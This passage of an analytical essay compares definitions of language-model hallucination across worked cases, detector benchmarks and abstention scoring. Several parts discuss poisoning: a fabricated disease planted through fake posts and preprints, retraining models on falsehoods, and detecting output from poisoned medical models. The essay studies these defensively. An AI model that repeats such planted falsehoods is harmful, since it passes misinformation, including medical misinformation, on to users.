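Suppose every document has the same weight and an answer counts as grounded if its support is above 0.5. If 1 percent of the documents on a medical question contain a planted falsehood and the rest contradict it, the falsehood has a support of 0.01. A model that repeats it is hallucinating, as most readers would say. But if the only documents about bixonimania in a corpus are the two posts and two preprints, and we ignore the disclaimer, the support for the disease is 1, because no document denies that it exists. Equal weights also fail for popular misconceptions. If 1,000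 web pages say that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis and 50 medical articles deny it, the claim has a support of 0.95. To bring this below 0.5, each article must weigh more than 20 times as much as a web page, and counting documents doesn't justify such a weight.

Counting how often a claim appears also favours whoever repeats it most, and repetition can mislead language models too. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training language models on true and false versions of the same facts, mixed in different proportions. When 50 to 100 percent of the versions were false, over 55 percent of the models' responses changed from correct to false. A definition based on frequency alone would fail to class many of these errors as hallucinations, because the repetition that misled the models would also make the false answers grounded.

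The corpus arguably contains better evidence of quality than numbers alone, such as which papers other papers cite. Weighting sources by citations would probably improve the results for misconceptions, but people can exploit citations too. Osmanovic Thunström gave her fictitious author a fictitious university because she expected academic sources to rank highly, and she believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal then made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. Citations are also only one of many things one could count. One would prefer them to, say, page length because cited work is more often true, and one can't learn that from the citations themselves.

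The simplest repair is to add a requirement of truth to the definition, and Wikipedia's editors had adopted a version of this by early 2024. Alber and others developed a similar remedy for poisoned medical models. Their software compares the medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of validated relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the software detected 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. This result shows that one can catch planted falsehoods without looking at the training data, provided that one trusts the people who compiled the graph. The figure does not show how many correct statements the software flagged by mistake.

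The definition could also count a confident answer as a hallucination if it is either false or not grounded in training data. Copied errors would then count because they are false, and lucky guesses because they are ungrounded. But to show that an answer is not a hallucination, one would have to search the training data and also consult the outside authority on the facts that Bang and colleagues wanted to do without.

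## What other definitions change, tested on the same cases

Most alternatives to the 2023 definition drop the clause about training data and require the answer to be false. They differ on what the answer must be false about and whether its wording matters. A few still require some kind of support, and others apply to the model's decision to answer instead of the answer itself.

### Falsehoods that read as fact

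By early 2024 Wikipedia's editors had settled on the definition "false or misleading information presented as fact". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, use "plausible falsehood". The definitions differ on hedged answers. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure, but Tesla's revenue may have been $13.6 billion" doesn't present the figure as fact, though the figure is just as plausible with the hedge. In Kalai and colleagues' mathematics, "plausible" only rules out nonsense, which current models rarely write. They count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one, though they grant that degrees of error would be more natural there.

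Kalai and colleagues have a technical reason for choosing falsity, since it lets them treat hallucination as binary classification, in which a program sorts items into two classes. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting answers to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. Suppose this classifier is tested on a set of answers, half of them valid and half random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on this test, provided that the model is well calibrated and each question has far more wrong answers than right ones. Decades of research on why classifiers fail therefore apply to language models too.

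Under this definition, hallucinations can have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found the single D. The answers 2 and 3 are false, so they are hallucinations under this definition. The 2023 definition would require checking whether the training corpus supports the claim that "DEEPSEEK" has two Ds, which is a strange way to judge a miscount. Kalai and colleagues also list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes, so a misconception that the model copied from its corpus counts as a hallucination too.

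A definition based on falsity cannot count a lucky guess as a hallucination. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to include such guesses in their survey of the field, *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, as "procedural hallucinations". In these answers every statement is true, but the model reached them by flawed reasoning or without evidence in its training data. They argue that such an answer is right only by coincidence, so the process that produced it is unreliable and will go wrong elsewhere.

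The idea is sensible, but the formula has problems. It counts a response as a procedural hallucination only if no training example supports any statement in it. If a model writes that Adam Kalai is a computer scientist and then guesses his birthday correctly, the first statement has support, so the response doesn't count. The formula also checks training examples one at a time, so a true conclusion that follows only from two documents together would count as a procedural hallucination even if the model reasoned correctly. Finally, Li and colleagues begin by defining a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable answers, which rules out a correctly guessed birthday.

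### Falsity relative to a chosen world

Whether a statement is false can depend on what it is compared with. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

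Liu and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions before they report any hallucinations. Their definition has four components:

1. The reference world, W, contains the possible states of affairs, the possible histories of the interaction and the rules that say which combinations are admissible. It can be a document, a database, a web page or the position on a chessboard.
2. The view function, V(W, x), picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input x and that the model is supposed to have access to.
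3. The conflict policy, P, says which source prevails when sources disagree.
4. The truth function, T, uses the world and the policy to mark each claim as true, false or unknown.

If C(y) is the set of claims that a reader can find in the output y, then

y hallucinates ⇔ T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

In one of their examples, a news article reports that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A model's summary gives the right revenue but says that TechCorp exceeded expectations. The reference world is the article, and the policy is that no outside knowledge can override it. The revenue figure is therefore true and the claim about expectations is false, so the summary contains a hallucination. In the Holmes case, the verdict depends on whether the reference world is the supplied sentence or the real world.

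The main benefit of the definition is that it makes results easier to compare. A technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" on summaries may do nothing for factual questions, and the definition makes it obvious that the two tests use different worlds. It also makes some tests much easier to build. In chess, software can use the board and the rules to check the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

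Liu and colleagues say that their definition covers earlier ones as special cases. For the 2023 definition, this works only with an awkward extra assumption. Suppose the training corpus is the reference world and contains nothing about Tesla's revenue. The claim that it was $13.6 billion is then unknown rather than false, so it isn't a hallucination. To count it as one, we would have to treat the corpus as complete and anything it doesn't support as false. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule for a web page, where the only buttons are those in the page's code, but nobody believes that a training corpus is complete in this sense. Extrinsic hallucinations raise the same difficulty. If an article never mentions China and its summary adds a claim about vaccine trials there, that claim is also unknown, unless we assume that the article leaves nothing out.

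Hedged claims mostly fall outside the definition. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a separate claim about the probability of X. They judge that claim only if it is precise enough to falsify, as in "X is 70% likely".

The formula and its explanation also do not quite match. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as a model's inaccurate internal picture of the world showing in its output. They distinguish it from incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. The formula applies only to the output and counts every false claim as a hallucination, whatever its cause. The flat Tesla figure therefore counts if the real revenue was different. To apply the explanation, one would first have to find out whether the model had a wrong figure stored or was uncertain and answered confidently anyway.

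Kees van Deemter had already warned of problems with such definitions in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), arguing that researchers were still unclear about important aspects of how to evaluate generated text. He examined existing classifications of hallucination and omission in systems that turn data into text, and proposed a logic-based synthesis of them. Omissions can also mislead. A summary that reported TechCorp's revenue but left out the missed expectations would contain no false claim, and no definition discussed here would count it as a hallucination, but it could give an investor much the same wrong impression as the false summary.

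### Confident errors

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. This definition keeps the word "confident" but replaces the clause about training data with incorrectness. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, which is the tone reading. They reject mere plausibility as a condition because current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output would satisfy it. They also argue that an unhedged error is more dangerous than a hedged one because it gives the reader no cue to check.

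Kim and colleagues examined how 91 papers on text models define hallucination. All the papers had "hallucination" in the title and were published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 35 percent define it as a confident or plausible error, 40 percent as any factual error, 21 percent as output unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4 percent as output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

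The audit has no category for definitions that refer to training data. Kim and colleagues put HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error, although HalluLens measures extrinsic hallucination against training data and treats factuality separately. The percentages therefore can't show how common the idea behind the 2023 definition still is.

### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues divide errors further by asking the same question again in different ways. They use up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five settings for picking tokens. If the answer to the original prompt is correct, the question gets no error label. Otherwise it gets one of three:

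- Semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly under at least one of the other conditions.
- Expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but voices uncertainty under at least one condition.
- Confabulation, if it gives a wrong answer without voicing uncertainty under every condition.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. In a semantic illusion, the model is thought to have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. The term comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know it was Noah. In a confabulation, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it, so it needs an outside source or more training.

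A correct answer does not always show that the model had the knowledge. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 conditions. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and makes an independent random guess in each condition. It has a 71 percent chance of hitting the right date at least once, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. With ten conditions, the chance is under 3 percent. Luck probably explains few of the actual cases, because the median question with this label was answered correctly with 13 to 17 percent of the paraphrases, depending on the model. But the possibility of lucky guesses is still a reason to prefer ten conditions to 450. Kim and colleagues also recommend about ten, but because the labels hardly change beyond that.

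Each label also applies to a question as a whole rather than to a single answer, which has odd results. If a chatbot flatly gives Tesla's revenue as $13.6 billion, but says "I don't know" to one paraphrase and never gives the right figure, the question is labeled expressed uncertainty. The flat answer then doesn't count as a hallucination, even though the user who read it saw no hedge. Conversely, if the chatbot first says "I don't know" and then answers a rephrased version correctly, the formula labels the question a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination. Both results conflict with the argument that confident errors matter because they give the reader no warning.

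The second of the two labelling schemes only added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With it, the share of confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent, and the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. The answers to the original prompts did not change.

### What 14 methods detect and correct

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions, and gave the methods only the original prompts. The table shows average scores for the seven detectors that estimate uncertainty. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of hallucination.

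| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, first scheme | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean score, with the added instruction | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, first scheme | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, with the added instruction | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, first scheme | 4% | 30% | 0% |

The clearest result is in the last row. When these methods tried to correct an error, they succeeded with almost a third of semantic illusions but hardly any confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better, but still corrected only about 20 percent of confabulations, perhaps because what they supplied was often not the missing fact. One objection is that confabulations are hard to correct by definition, since no rephrasing helps. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling and that the gap also appears with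 methods that do not rephrase anything. This answers only part of the objection, because questions that a model gets wrong under every condition would still be among the hardest for almost any method.

They also conclude that the detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination under their definition, and they count a high score on those cases as a failure. This seems unfair for the second scheme. Most of the questions with that label had been confabulations under the first scheme, so the model's answer to the original prompt was wrong, and a detector that flagged that answer was correct. The detectors also varied widely in the shares they missed, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so small differences between the averages mean little.

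Performance also depended on the type of uncertainty signal. Methods that analyze the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no hedging. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use internal activations were best at finding confabulations. This fits the evidence that a model can have an internal signal that it lacks knowledge and still answer.

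### Several meanings of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" has no settled meaning either. The US standards institute NIST uses it for hallucination as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors that change with the random seed, and Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rephrasing corrects, though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

The last two meanings overlap only partly. A model that gives a different wrong account of the protein stard10 each time is confabulating in both senses. If one of its accounts is right, Farquhar and colleagues would still call the wrong ones confabulations, while Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion. A model that always says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, however one asks, confabulates only in the sense of Kim and colleagues. They appeal to the word's clinical origin, where it refers to the false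 accounts patients give to fill memory gaps after brain damage. That origin fits an invented answer about stard10 better than a misconception the model learned from thousands of web pages.

### Answering when one should abstain

One can also define hallucination by what the model does. It hallucinates if it answers when it should have declined. This requires a rule for when it should decline, and Kalai and colleagues supply one in the form of a scoring system for tests. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

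p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstention if this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two terms containing pt cancel, which leaves p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, a model that assigns $13.6 billion a probability of 0.20 would lose 0.6 points on average by giving that answer.

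Ordinary tests, which reward guessing, correspond to a threshold of 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They propose writing the threshold into the instructions of existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others reward guessing.

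The rule also helps with a problem in the statistical reading of the 2023 definition, which needs a cut-off for "confident" but gives no basis for choosing one. The rule sets the cut-off according to how serious an error would be. However, the behavioural definition counts answers below the cut-off as hallucinations, while the statistical reading counts unsupported answers above it.

A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate p, its chance of being right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Their scores are those of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t, so a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the expected score is p − t. They trained a separate selector to judge whether each of the model's answers was right and to withhold the doubtful ones. The baseline was the model's own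 judgement of its answers, adjusted for calibration.

On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it also beat the baseline but scored worse than a system that always says "I don't know". Training the model itself by reinforcement learning did not consistently improve results. The rule for when to abstain is therefore simple, but a system that follows it well on one set of questions may not follow it well on another.

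Other researchers decide when a model should abstain by looking at the evidence it was given. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes a hallucination as text that a model generates from what it has learned and presents as if evidence supported it. Evidence here means the user's data, retrieved passages, explicit computation or citations. This still requires grounding but nearly reverses the 2023 definition, because training data alone no longer counts as support.

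One of Hintsanen's tests shows the difference. She gave three OpenAI models 100 questions from TruthfulQA with an empty space where the evidence should be, and counted every answer as a hallucination. Without instructions to abstain, all three models had a hallucination rate of 100 percent, though some of their answers were surely true and widely stated in their training data. Hintsanen says that the figure does not measure factual accuracy, and it is a fine measure of whether a model declines to answer when it has no document to rely on, but most readers would be surprised to see it called a hallucination rate.

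In another test, each of ten questions came with two contradictory sources, and the models were supposed to abstain. A filter that withheld unstable or poorly supported answers missed seven of GPT-4o-mini's ten hallucinations because the model kept answering from the same source. Telling GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed all ten hallucinations, but the model also declined one of ten answerable questions. With so few questions, these results are only suggestive.

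### One model, three hallucination rates

Researchers who agree on which answers are hallucinations can still report different rates if they divide by different totals. The short-answer results from HalluLens show how much this matters. The first two rows follow from the published figures. The last row applies the behavioural idea by measuring how often a model answered when it did not have the right answer.

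| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 43% | 24% |
| Questions the model answered | 45% | 56% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 92% | 30% |

Claude 3 Sonnet is worse than GPT-4o by the second measure and far better by the third, because it gave fewer correct answers but declined more often. HalluLens uses the second measure as its hallucination rate, and Terven and colleagues call it selective risk. They report it alongside the share of questions answered, so that a model can't look good just by answering almost nothing.

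### Eight cases

The final table applies the definitions to the same eight answers:

1. **Invented figure.** A chatbot states flatly that Tesla's revenue last quarter was $13.6 billion. The figure is wrong, the training data contains nothing on the subject, and the answer probability is 0.20.
2. **Hedged figure.** It writes "I'm not sure, but" and says that the revenue may have been $13.6 billion.
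3. **Misconception.** It says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, as many web pages do.
4. **Outdated fact.** In December 2024, a model with data up to September 2023 says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics.
5. **Lucky guess.** It states an obscure person's birthday without a hedge and happens to be right. The training data does not contain the date.
6. **New proof.** GPT-6 Astra disproves Erdős's conjecture about sets with distinct sums, and software confirms each step.
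7. **Unfaithful summary.** A news article misprints the year in which the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine as 2021. The summary gives 2019, which is correct and is in the training data.
8. **Planted falsehood.** A chatbot that learned about bixonimania from the invented posts describes it as a real disease.

In the table, an answer counts as grounded if a training document states it or the model derives it from what the documents state. The table uses a probability cut-off of 0.5 and assumes that the model gives its answers in cases 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 a higher probability than that. For Liu and colleagues, the reference is today's world, except in case 7, where it is the article. The column for Kim and colleagues applies their basic definition to the single answer and leaves out the paraphrases. In the last column, only "I don't know" counts as abstaining.

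| Case | 2023, statistical | 2023, tone | False, presented as fact | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Should have abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented figure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Hedged figure | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Misconception | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Outdated fact | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Lucky guess | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
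| 6. New proof | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Unfaithful summary | No | No | No | Yes | Depends | No |
| 8. Planted falsehood | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The statistical reading counts none of the eight answers as hallucinations, because the three without support have low probabilities and the other five have support. On the table's assumptions, it excludes even the example that Wikipedia's editors wrote, though it would include the claim, with a probability of 0.99, that J.K. Rowling published her own novel.

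The tone reading and the definitions based on falsity agree that the flatly stated Tesla figure is a hallucination. They disagree when an answer is false but supported by the training data, as with the misconception, the outdated fact and the planted falsehood, or true but unsupported, as with the lucky guess. On the lucky guess, Li and colleagues agree with the 2023 definition.

The definitions based on falsity give different results only for the summary, which is true of the world but doesn't match its document. Kim and colleagues accept that incorrectness can be measured against a source or against the facts, but they tested only questions without documents, so whether the summary counts as a hallucination under their definition depends on which standard one picks. Liu and colleagues require that choice in advance. Other choices would also change the results for their definition in the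 table. If the reference were a copy of Wikipedia from September 2023, the answer about Tokyo would be true. If a chatbot found the posts about bixonimania by searching, and the policy said that retrieved documents override everything else, its description of the disease would not be a hallucination.

The new proof gets the same verdict in every column, but only because of how the table defines "grounded". If "grounded" required a document that states the result directly, a verified mathematical discovery would count as a hallucination under both the tone reading and the statistical reading.

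The last column marks only the two Tesla answers and the lucky guess, which are the answers the model made up. Whether an answer is hedged or true makes no difference. A more lenient version could count "I'm not sure, but" as abstention, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to signal uncertainty besides "I don't know". The column matches the invented answers only as long as the model gives them low probabilities. The answer about Rowling, with a probability of 0.99, would pass.
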